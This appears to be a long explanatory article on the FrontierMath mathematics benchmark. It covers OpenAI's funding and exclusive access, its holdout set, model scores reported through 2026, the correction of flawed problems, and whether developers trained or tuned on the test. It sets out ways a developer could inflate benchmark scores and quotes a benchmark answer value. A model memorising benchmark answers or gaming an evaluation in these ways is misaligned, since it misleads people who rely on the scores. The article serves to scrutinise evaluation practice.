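That same week, Glazer wrote that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score and was "currently developing a hold-out dataset" to do so. In its formal clarification, Epoch AI said it was "finalizing" 50 problems.

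The difference mattered because people were asking whether they could trust the o3 score, and a finished holdout would have let Epoch AI check it. Without one, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word and Glazer's opinion. Glazer thought the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test.

Glazer had written that OpenAI would have no prior exposure to the holdout problems. Under the formal terms, however, OpenAI would receive the problem statements, and Epoch AI would withhold only the solutions.

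In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, called the result an illusion of a holdout set. He argued that if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same, or pay the original authors for their solutions. He also rejected Glazer's point about incentives. A scientist caught lying loses a career, but in Romer's view a technology company may need a lie to last only until it has an unbeatable lead over its competitors.

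Romer is right that hiding the solutions can't stop a company that is determined to cheat. At $1,000 a problem, new solutions to all 50 would cost about $50,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a holdout of this kind works well against more ordinary problems, such as a file of solutions ending up in the training data by mistake, because it would be hard for OpenAI to obtain the missing solutions by accident. The Tier 4 holdout goes further towards meeting Romer's objection because the problem statements are withheld too.

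He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch AI tested a model called o3 three months later, so he was wrong about the product, but that model was not the December version that the 25% score came from.

Even a finished holdout of 50 problems can detect only large differences. If a model solves 25% of the 250 open problems, chance could easily move its holdout score by 6 points in either direction, and the score would have to fall to about 12% before the gap looked clearly suspicious. On the 20 Tier 4 holdout problems, one more solution raises the score by 5 points.

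### Three different complaints

In January 2025, critics objected to secrecy, unequal access, or the help the benchmark gave a developer. Many objected to all three, but the complaints are independent, and fixing one can make another worse.

The complaint about secrecy does not depend on whether OpenAI saw any of the problems. Contributors decided whether to take part, and for how much money, without knowing who the customer was. meemi pointed out that many people will work for less if they think they are helping a nonprofit. One LessWrong commenter objected only to the concealment, not to Epoch AI taking OpenAI's money or to OpenAI having the solutions. Disclosure would fully resolve this complaint in future projects, and Epoch AI promised it to later contributors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch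 AI also lists OpenAI as the client for the 2026 data audit.

Disclosure doesn't resolve the complaint that unequal access is unfair to other developers. In December 2024 OpenAI could run FrontierMath in-house, choose its own scaffold and budget, and decide when to announce the result. Google and Anthropic could have obtained scores only through Epoch AI. OpenAI compared its 25% score with an earlier record of 2%, which came from tests that Epoch AI had run under its own conditions. OpenAI's ownership prevents Epoch AI from equalizing access by giving the problems to every developer or to none. Epoch AI owns a later benchmark outright and sells access to its answer-checking programs to any buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

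Some people object that a good private test lets a company improve its models faster. Giving every developer a copy would only strengthen this objection, because they oppose the access itself, however open and equal it is. Some contributors cared about AI safety and may have thought they were helping to build a system to warn the public when models were becoming dangerous.

Not all the contributors felt deceived. In a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one mathematician said it had been clear from the beginning, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. The mathematician thought the work did less for safety, relative to how much it advanced AI, than their other research did, and had drafted an email withdrawing but never sent it. They were glad to have stayed and learned from working on something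 with a direct impact, "even if the sign of the impact is ambiguous".

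## How did later model launches use the scores?

OpenAI kept citing FrontierMath scores after the argument over who owned the benchmark. It reported a score for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, listed scores for both tiers in the opening table of its GPT-5.2 announcement that December, and included GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score in its opening lines about the model in September 2026. Other developers had no copy of the problems, so they had to rely on tests by Epoch AI or, presumably, by OpenAI.

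### The launches of 2025

ChatGPT agent was a version of ChatGPT that could operate its own computer. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI called FrontierMath the hardest known mathematics benchmark and wrote that the agent had solved 27.4% of it, beating o3 and o4-mini "by a wide margin".

A footnote gives the test conditions in much more detail than OpenAI had offered for o3. OpenAI ran the agent on Tiers 1-3, averaged 16 attempts at each question, and had Epoch AI grade the answers. The agent had a web browser, a terminal and 128,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI had tested the two older models with only Python scripts and 100,000 tokens. The margin may therefore partly reflect the agent's extra tools and tokens rather than a better model, and OpenAI's post doesn't separate the two effects.

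Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, and its results suggest that the browser and terminal weren't essential. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reports 26.3% for GPT-5 "with python tool only", about a point below the agent, and 22.1% for the smaller GPT-5 mini. It also lists o3 at 15.8%, well above the roughly 10% that Epoch AI had measured in April, and OpenAI gave no reason for the difference.

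FrontierMath was not yet a main selling point. The text of OpenAI's general announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), reports 94.6% on the AIME and 88.4% on GPQA but does not mention FrontierMath. *GPT-5 benchmarks*, a roundup by the software vendor Runbear, lists a FrontierMath score of 32.1% for GPT-5 pro, a version that uses more computing power on each question. Within a month, OpenAI's new products thus had scores of 26%, 27% and 32%, depending on the version and its tools.

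After the trouble over o3, outsiders had good reason to check the scores that companies reported. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the Tiers 1-3 problems 32 times and found that it solved 29% of them in a single run. This time the independent score was slightly higher than OpenAI's own.

Epoch AI also tested the products that used the most compute on Tier 4 that month. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems (13%), Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scored lower than both. Epoch AI called GPT-5 Pro's score a new record but noted that its one-problem lead was not statistically significant. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro again in its usual scaffold, the model solved a different set of six problems.

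By December, FrontierMath had become prominent in launch marketing. Two of the ten rows in the opening table of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) are for FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on Tiers 1-3, up from 31.0% for GPT-5.1, and 14.6% on Tier 4, up from 12.5%. OpenAI called the Tiers 1-3 score a new state of the art. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025) featured the mathematics in its headline and reported the 40.3% as an industry record.

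OpenAI claimed the record only for Tiers 1-3, where its lead over Google's Gemini 3 Pro was smaller than the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead on Tier 4. The press also gave readers little help in comparing the two companies. The table in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* leaves both FrontierMath rows blank for Google's model.

### How the scores rose on the original version

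These are the main results on v1, the version of FrontierMath in use until June 2026:

| Date | Model | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 27.4% | – | OpenAI; Epoch AI graded | Browser, terminal, 128,000 tokens |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 26.3% | – | OpenAI | Python only, high effort |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI | Web app with search; same score in usual scaffold |
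| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | – | 10% | Epoch AI | Web app with search |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI | Usual scaffold |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 40.3% | 14.6% | OpenAI | Python, maximum effort |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Epoch AI | By hand on the ChatGPT website |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 47.6% | 27.1% | OpenAI | Maximum effort |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI | Access before release |
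| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | 35.4% | OpenAI | Maximum effort |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 39.6% | OpenAI | Maximum effort |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.8% | 22.9% | Not stated; listed by OpenAI | Not stated |
| Apr 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 16.7% | Not stated; listed by OpenAI | Not stated |
| Spring 2026 | AI co-mathematician (Google) | – | 48% | Epoch AI | 48 hours per problem, no token limit |

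Tier 4 scores rose faster than the rest. Between December and April, OpenAI's standard model gained 21 points on Tier 4 and 11 points on Tiers 1-3.

The largest single increase, to GPT-5.2 Pro's 31%, came from Epoch AI rather than from a launch. OpenAI had left the Pro column blank in December. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch AI's scaffold kept timing out when it called the model through OpenAI's API, so staff typed the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand. The model solved 15 problems, including four that no earlier model had solved.

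While checking the answers, Epoch AI found faults in two of the problems and raised the scores of several models it had wrongly marked down. Such corrections are one reason a score can change after a launch. The results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, lists GPT-5.2 at 40.7% on Tiers 1-3 and 18.8% on Tier 4, up from 40.3% and 14.6% in December. The increases amount to one more problem on Tiers 1-3 and two more on Tier 4. Epoch AI's correction accounts for one of the two additional Tier 4 problems.

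By then OpenAI was quoting Epoch AI's results in its posts. The March table lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 38.0% on Tier 4, but a single run on 48 problems can't produce that score, since 18 correct answers would be 37.5%. OpenAI had presumably copied the rounded 38% from Epoch AI, which had tested the model before its release. A "launch score" can therefore come from a company's test of its own product or from an outside test that the company chose to quote, and OpenAI's tables don't label which is which.

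### What OpenAI said the scores meant

In *Advancing science and math with GPT-5.2* (2025), published the day it released the model, OpenAI argued that better results on tests such as FrontierMath "reflect not a narrow skill, but stronger general reasoning and abstraction". It expected these abilities to carry over directly into coding, data analysis and experimental design, and linked them to progress towards artificial general intelligence.

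This is a much larger claim than "the model solved 117 of 290 problems", and a FrontierMath score can't establish it. The post's main evidence is a single case in which GPT-5.2 Pro proved an open result in statistical learning theory. Researchers gave the model the problem without a proof outline, then checked its argument with outside experts. That is good evidence that the model could do some research mathematics, but it isn't evidence that skill at mathematics transfers to coding.

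Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of capability, the ECI, and computes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Anthropic's Claude models in May 2026 were better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would suggest. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

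If gains in mathematics carried over as directly as OpenAI suggested, the best model at mathematics would probably also be the best at coding. The gaps between mathematics and general scores are small, though, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 they were within a point. The data are consistent with a broad ability that most new models share and some specialisation by each company, and a FrontierMath score reflects both.

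The specialisation also affects which benchmarks a company wants to show, because every company puts its best numbers at the top of an announcement. The opening table of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) has nine rows, and an OpenAI model comes first in each. Two of the rows are for FrontierMath, which was one of OpenAI's best benchmarks at the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and, without tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. OpenAI reported those results further down the page.

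### One launch, several headlines

The GPT-5.5 launch shows how much a comparison between models depends on which row of OpenAI's table is quoted. SiliconANGLE (2026) chose the Tier 4 row and reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6%, "nearly double" the 22.9% of Claude Opus 4.7. Both numbers match the table, but the first is about 1.7 times the second.

The same table also included less dramatic comparisons. On Tiers 1-3, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% and Opus 4.7 scored 43.8%, a lead of about a fifth. GPT-5.5 Pro also costs six times as much per token as the standard GPT-5.5. If the reporter had used the standard model, the Tier 4 lead would have shrunk to 1.5 times.

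Either result is reasonable to quote. Tier 4 is harder and was further from saturation, so it was arguably the more interesting comparison. But the "nearly double" is based on 19 problems solved against 11. The smaller lead on Tiers 1-3, 152 problems against 127, is at least as good evidence that OpenAI's model was really better.

The number of attempts can change a headline score just as much. OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 27.1% for the standard GPT-5.4. Epoch AI ran the model ten more times for *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and counted every problem it solved at least once. On that measure, called pass@10, the model scored 38%, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro in one run.

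Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1-3 show how the effect grows and then fades:

| Attempts | Problems solved at least once (of 290) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

With eight attempts at each problem, GPT-5 would have scored above the 40.3% that OpenAI announced as a record two months later. Nobody at OpenAI claimed this, and it would have been misleading because users have no answer key to pick out the right attempt. The table is more useful for showing how much luck affects a single run. In a typical run, GPT-5 would miss about a third of the problems it solved at least once in 32 runs.

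Epoch AI considers web search fair on FrontierMath, since the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too. But a search can make a hard problem easier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and in Epoch AI's preliminary analysis it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding such a paper is a research skill, but the problem's author didn't know the preprint existed and had meant to test a different skill.

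### Google's AI co-mathematician

In spring 2026, a system built around a language model set the Tier 4 record, scoring more than twice what the model had scored by itself. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, a workspace that Google DeepMind built for mathematicians. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with the user, divides it into goals and assigns these to other agents, which search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review one another's drafts. All the agents run on commercially available Gemini models with no special training.

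The system normally asks for help when it gets stuck, and it produces a long report. To test it on FrontierMath, the developers built a mode that takes one question, works only on solving it, and must return one final answer within 48 hours. Most attempts finished well before that.

Epoch AI ran the test blind, with its own staff entering the Tier 4 problems and collecting the answers. The developers could not see the problems or the system's work on them. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, including three that no system had solved in Epoch AI's earlier tests. It missed two that at least one other system had solved. In the paper's abstract, Google described the result as "a new high score among all AI systems evaluated".

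Blind testing rules out some of the worries about o3. Google's engineers couldn't steer the system during the run, restart it after a bad attempt or choose the better of two answers. They also didn't choose the problems or grade the answers, which made this a better check than OpenAI's tests of its own models.

The co-mathematician's 48% isn't comparable with other scores, because the system used its own tools instead of Epoch AI's scaffold and had no token limit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than the systems it beat. They liken an attempt to a long session of AI-assisted programming, which is too vague for a cost comparison, and their account of the FrontierMath test includes no token count or price.

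The tools alone can matter a great deal. On one of Google's internal test problems, about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician turned the question into a logic puzzle that standard software can solve, then developed the code over many steps in files it could save and reopen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working alone, tried to solve the same problem by pure theory, which was far harder. It could run code, but its test setup made it difficult to develop anything elaborate. Epoch AI's Python tool, which saves nothing between runs, has a similar limitation.

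The best available comparison is with Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, which scored 19% on Tier 4 according to Zheng and colleagues. (OpenAI's April table lists 16.7%, one problem fewer.) Zheng and colleagues credit the rise from 19% to 48% to parallel lines of work, compulsory reviews and better tools. Some of the rise must also come from using more computation, but they didn't test how Gemini 3.1 Pro would do with the same amount, used for example on hundreds of separate attempts and a vote on the answer.

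In the GPT-5.4 experiment, ten attempts added 11 points to the model's Tier 4 score, even with an answer key to pick out the successes. Google's co-mathematician gained 29 points over its base model and had to commit to one answer, so simple repetition looks like a weak explanation for its gain. The comparison is rough, because Google's system may have used far more than ten times the computation of a single run, and the two base models differ.

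The lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, the best earlier model in the table, was four problems, or about 8 points. With 48 problems, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The result shows convincingly that a good scaffold can more than double a model's score, but it is weak evidence that Google had overtaken OpenAI at mathematics.

### After the correction

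Scores jumped when Epoch AI switched to the corrected v2 in June 2026, partly because models now got credit for right answers that were marked wrong under v1. Epoch AI's results page for GPT-5 shows 22% on Tier 4 of v2, while the stronger GPT-5 Pro had scored 13% on v1.

Tier 4 scores on v2 are normally out of the 41 private problems:

| Date | Model | Tier 4 (v2) | Problems solved | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
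| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 | Not stated; listed by OpenAI |
| By Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | Not stated; listed by OpenAI |
| By Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | Not stated; listed by OpenAI |
| By Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 41 | Epoch AI |

Anthropic had closed the gap of April. Claude Fable 5 solved two more Tier 4 problems than GPT-5.6 Sol.

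OpenAI retook the lead in September. It announced near the top of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score" and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The Next Web (2026) listed the rise from 83.0% to 97.6%, a difference of six problems, among the launch's most striking numbers.

According to a note under OpenAI's tables, each score is "the maximum at any effort". In April, OpenAI had run GPT-5.5 at one fixed setting. Taking the best of several settings favours a model slightly, because scores vary by chance between runs and the highest is more likely to come from a lucky one. This can't have mattered much for Astra, which missed only one problem, but it could easily add a problem or two to the scores of models in the middle of the table.

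The announcement also quotes Greg Burnham, who helps to run Epoch AI's mathematics evaluations: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." OpenAI placed this at the head of the passage on science and mathematics. The quotation doesn't mention FrontierMath, and Epoch AI had published many results that were inconvenient for OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and was now quoting someone from the organisation that built it to advertise a model that had nearly completed the benchmark.

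Tiers 1-3 no longer appear in the GPT-6 Astra tables. OpenAI didn't explain why, but by March 2026 it had also dropped the AIME from its results tables, after GPT-5.2 scored 100% on it in December 2025. OpenAI may have dropped both because a test that every leading model passes doesn't help to sell a new one. It doesn't drop every such test, as GPQA Diamond was still in the tables in September, with six models scoring between 92% and 96%.

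On 29 September, Epoch AI recorded a Tier 4 score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol at the model's maximum setting. Later models could match that score but not beat it, so Tier 4 would not remain a selling point for long.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters predicted the scores for the end of 2025 fairly well, and the median answer in the AI Digest's survey was almost exactly right. Their predictions for 2026 were much less accurate.

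In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd graded 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters and had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best models had reached 94% by September. That figure presumably refers to Tiers 1-3, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored higher than 94% on Tier 4.

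Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 was too low, whether it referred to Tiers 1-3 or Tier 4. GPT-5.2 passed 32% on Tiers 1-3 in December 2025, a year early, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it on Tier 4 the following March. The correction of the benchmark makes the error look somewhat larger than it was, because Todd can't have allowed for a change in the marking. On the uncorrected problems, the best score on Tiers 1-3 in April 2026 was 52.4%, still 20 points above the forecast with eight months left.

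Epoch AI was surprised too. When it introduced Tier 4 in mid-2025, it wrote that some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted by Zheng and colleagues). GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 private problems a little over a year later. By then, Epoch AI had removed seven of the original 50 problems in the correction, so a few of those it thought might last decades may have been removed without any model solving them.

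## What did the scores measure, given the errors in the problems?

Epoch AI removed seven problems from Tier 4 in its June 2026 correction, but it found errors in 147 of the 350 original problems overall. Every score that developers had quoted until then therefore came from a test with a badly flawed answer key. The correction changed the marking but not the format, so a model still gets full credit for the right number, however it arrived at it.

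### From one error in twenty to two in five

After the 2024 subsample suggested errors in about 1 in 20 problems, Besiroglu and colleagues planned to expand the expert review and pay larger bounties for error reports. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the original error rate at 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

Errors in two public problems suggested that the true error rate was higher. In early 2025 David Matolcsi, the former olympiad medallist who had tested o3-mini on Hungarian school problems, noticed within five minutes that one of the five public samples made no sense as printed. The problem, about Artin's primitive root conjecture, had been public for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the mistake. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected another public problem after finding that several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question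 as printed but was not the answer its author intended.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. In the notice, Epoch AI didn't name the AI models, explain how they looked for errors or define "fatal". For its 2025 estimate, it had counted a problem as erroneous if the problem's statement was fatally ambiguous or its answer key or checking program was faulty. Any of these errors can make a model lose a point for correct mathematics.

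By 12 June the figure had risen to 42%, and Epoch AI described the errors as "small but critical". The human reviewers may have found errors that the AI had missed, or the final count may include less serious ones. The change log gives only totals:

| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1-3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
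| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

If the 2024 subsample was typical, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. This isn't very surprising, since a specialist might need days to solve one of these problems, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution instead is likely to accept the author's assumptions. A model that can solve the problem from scratch provides an independent answer, and if that answer differs from the key, a person knows to check the problem. This is presumably why the audit worked in 2026 and would have failed in 2024, when models solved almost none of the problems.

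An audit of this kind would miss any problem for which the model and the author give the same wrong answer. As of mid-November 2026, Epoch AI had listed no further corrections. By then GPT-6.1 Sol had matched all 41 private Tier 4 answers, so if any of those answers is still wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer.

Some later accounts make the error rate sound routine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that Epoch AI considered the 42% comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test. But Epoch AI was referring to the 5% error rate when it made that comparison in 2024.

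### How much of the jump came from the correction?

Epoch AI reported that scores were higher across the board on v2 and that models ranked similarly. Digital Applied compared some v1 and v2 scores, taking the v2 scores from a secondary leaderboard. GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and Google's AI co-mathematician from 48% to about 76%. Digital Applied concluded that correct answers had been marked wrong on v1, since the models hadn't changed.

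The corrections probably explain most of the increase, but they can't explain all of it. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19 private Tier 4 problems in OpenAI's April test. Its v2 score of 78.0% corresponds to 32 out of 41, which is 13 more, but Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems in the whole tier. Even if the model had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, it must also have solved at least one uncorrected problem that it had previously failed.

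The test conditions had also changed. OpenAI ran the April test itself, while the v2 comparison used Epoch AI's standard scaffold at maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. With so few problems, luck could also have added one or two correct answers.

The ranking of models held despite the errors because a broken problem usually lowers every model's score. But errors narrow the gaps between the strongest models, since a model that already solves nearly all the sound problems can barely improve its score. On v1, OpenAI's best score on Tiers 1-3 rose only from 50% to 52.4% between March and April 2026. That looked like a slowdown, but it may have been because few sound problems were left to solve.

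### The problems that no model solved

Eight months before the audit, Greg Burnham had tried to estimate where that top was, in the Epoch AI article that reported the 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1-3. The share of problems solved at least once had levelled off at 46%, and he guessed that it would stay below 50% however often he repeated the test. He then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had ever solved, and it solved none of them.

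Burnham also pooled these runs with 95 others that Epoch AI had collected from several developers' models. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT agent, which could search the web and solved 14 problems that no other model did.

He acknowledged that his estimate of the ceiling was rough. He added 7 points for problems that further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent might solve, and 6 more for all the other models, for a total of 70%. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, he concluded that about 20% were sound but probably too hard for the models.

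By the audit's count, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty, which leaves 172 sound ones, or 57%. That is almost exactly the share of problems that models had solved at least once by October 2025. So if no faulty problem could be marked correct, models had solved practically every sound problem by then.

This is an inference from two sets of published figures, and Epoch AI has not drawn it. The assumption behind it is also too strong, because a model can sometimes get credit on a faulty problem by working out what the author meant. For example, the printed rule in the matrix problem about S₅ is wrong, but a model that reads it sensibly gets the expected answer. The Artin problem's author said that models had found approximately correct answers despite the nonsensical formula, so they had basically understood the question. Some of the 165 solved problems were therefore probably faulty, and some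 of the 125 unsolved ones were sound but hard.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the inference, that a v1 score of 52% meant a v2 score roughly in the high eighties. Between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems were sound, depending on how many of the ten public ones had errors. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 152 of the private problems in April 2026. If all 152 were sound, it solved between 88% and 94% of the sound problems. Its v2 score was 87.7%, according to Digital Applied.

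Burnham's article also cited an Epoch AI projection that FrontierMath scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Scores on v1 never reached that level, and probably couldn't have, however good the models were.

### Right answers without proofs

Even if the answer key had no errors, a correct answer wouldn't show that the model could justify it. Long answers rule out blind guessing, but a model might compute some small cases, find a pattern and apply it to the large case without a reason why the pattern holds.

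How well a problem resists guessing depends on its author. The mathematician who wrote the Artin problem treated this as a critical constraint, but thought FrontierMath problems varied greatly in how well they met it. Another contributor, Daniel Litt, had written that he hadn't fully internalised the requirement. Outsiders can't see the private problems, so they can't tell how many points were easy to get by guessing.

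Research on other tests suggests that models' final answers can be right much more often than their written reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the gap was about 16 percentage points. In the paper's own tests, models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, and much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. The gap was smaller for the best and largest models, so it is probably a bigger problem for FrontierMath scores from 2024 and 2025 than for recent ones.

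*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a single false claim in the middle of a proof can invalidate the argument, even when each later step follows from the one before. FrontierMath's grading program would detect such an error only if the final number came out wrong.

Answer-only grading can also make a model look worse than it is. Bartosz Naskręcki analysed eleven independent attempts at a Tier 4 problem he wrote, whose solution has seven conceptual steps. Only one attempt produced the correct integer and the other ten scored zero, yet between them the eleven attempts had found most of the solution.

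### Why good scores went with poor olympiad results

In early 2025, models that did well on FrontierMath were surprisingly bad at school competitions that require proofs. Matolcsi thought the main cause was the kind of problem. He compared FrontierMath to the AIME, where every answer is an integer. He found that the main idea in an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is in calculating correctly in about 12 minutes. He had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and knew how hard it was to find creative ones. He assumed that many FrontierMath problems were creative, but not all.

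Matolcsi said that if the next model scored 60%, he would have no way of knowing whether it had advanced from eighth-grade to ninth-grade level at proofs or become as good as a researcher. Burnham similarly suspected that a significant chunk of the problems needed advanced techniques but only fairly straightforward uses of them. Such problems look impossible to most people because they don't know the techniques, but language models have been trained on text about nearly all of them.

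Models showed the same weakness on other tests. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) describes how models did on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The best model averaged less than 25%, and the graders found flawed logic, unjustified assumptions and a lack of creativity.

The pattern was still visible in a much stronger model in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, reports a record 29% on FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 and the equivalent of a bronze medal on the 2025 IMO. Epoch AI did not see the model solve any IMO problems that required greater creativity or more intricate proofs. It interpreted the FrontierMath record as a sign of better background knowledge and more precise computation, a narrower and more believable reading than "research-level reasoning".

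The models' weakness at proofs was never absolute, though. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the author recalls thinking at the time of the USA olympiad that models such as o3-mini already had much of the raw material for many of its problems, including a fairly hard one that Google's Deep Think later solved. FrontierMath scores may have reflected this raw material before the models could reliably turn it into proofs.

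### What later proofs have changed

By June 2026, First Proof, the project in which mathematicians grade complete arguments, had provided better evidence about proofs. It tested AI systems on ten research problems, and the best model got six or seven basically right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The graders met at Harvard for two days and passed a proof if its flaws were minor and likely to be easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions. The count is given as a range because a few proofs were borderline.

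Two days after that article appeared, Epoch AI published v2, and the best model scored 88% on its Tier 4. The two results aren't directly comparable, and ten problems is a very small sample, but a model that can write six publishable proofs out of ten is doing more than guessing numbers. The Scientific American article describes the models as especially good at finding obscure references and tirelessly trying familiar techniques in new settings. FrontierMath also rewards these strengths. Lauren Williams, of the First Proof team, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a few of the solutions were correct, novel and significantly different from the human authors' proofs.

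This makes it much easier to believe that the high scores of 2026 reflect real mathematical ability. But it is weak evidence about the earlier scores, because a proof written in 2026 can't show that o3 or GPT-5 had a valid argument behind each correct answer.

A nearly perfect score on problems with known answers also doesn't mean that a model can solve most open ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures, selected for interest and difficulty from problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a lucky guess earned no credit. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 98% on Tier 4, scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI reports on its results page that 17 of the 68 conjectures have since been solved, counting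 solutions by people as well as by AI.

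## Did developers train or tune on FrontierMath?

OpenAI probably did no large-scale training on the FrontierMath problems. In Epoch AI's tests, OpenAI's models failed most of the Tier 4 problems whose solutions the company had, and did better on the problems the company had never received. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI used the score as feedback while building its models. An employee denied this for o1 and o3, but nobody has published a similar denial for later models, and the held-out problems are a poor way to check for this.

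### What each practice would leave behind

A developer that wanted a higher score could do four different things, and each should leave different evidence:

| What the developer does | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Trains on the problems or their solutions | Much higher scores on the problems it has solutions to than on held-out ones; answers that repeat mistakes in the key |
| Uses the score as feedback when choosing between versions of a model | At most a small advantage on the visible problems; internal records of repeated test runs |
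| Buys or writes similar problems and trains on those | Equal gains on visible and held-out problems, but smaller gains on other kinds of mathematics |
| Gives mathematics more staff, data or computing power because people watch the score | Faster progress in mathematics than in other skills; internal targets that mention the benchmark |

Training on the problems would break OpenAI's verbal promise to Epoch AI, and it could produce a high score without much mathematical ability. The practices lower in the table can make a model better at mathematics, and they leave less evidence for outsiders to find.

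Google and Anthropic don't have the answer key, so they would struggle to train on the solutions or to run the test repeatedly during development. But they can buy similar problems or assign more people to mathematics, just as OpenAI can.

### What OpenAI has denied

Nat McAleese made the main denial in January 2025, during the argument over who owned the benchmark. He wrote that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". He also said OpenAI had not trained on any data it had derived from FrontierMath, modelled on it or aimed at it. He said he was extremely confident because OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after picking the version it would announce.

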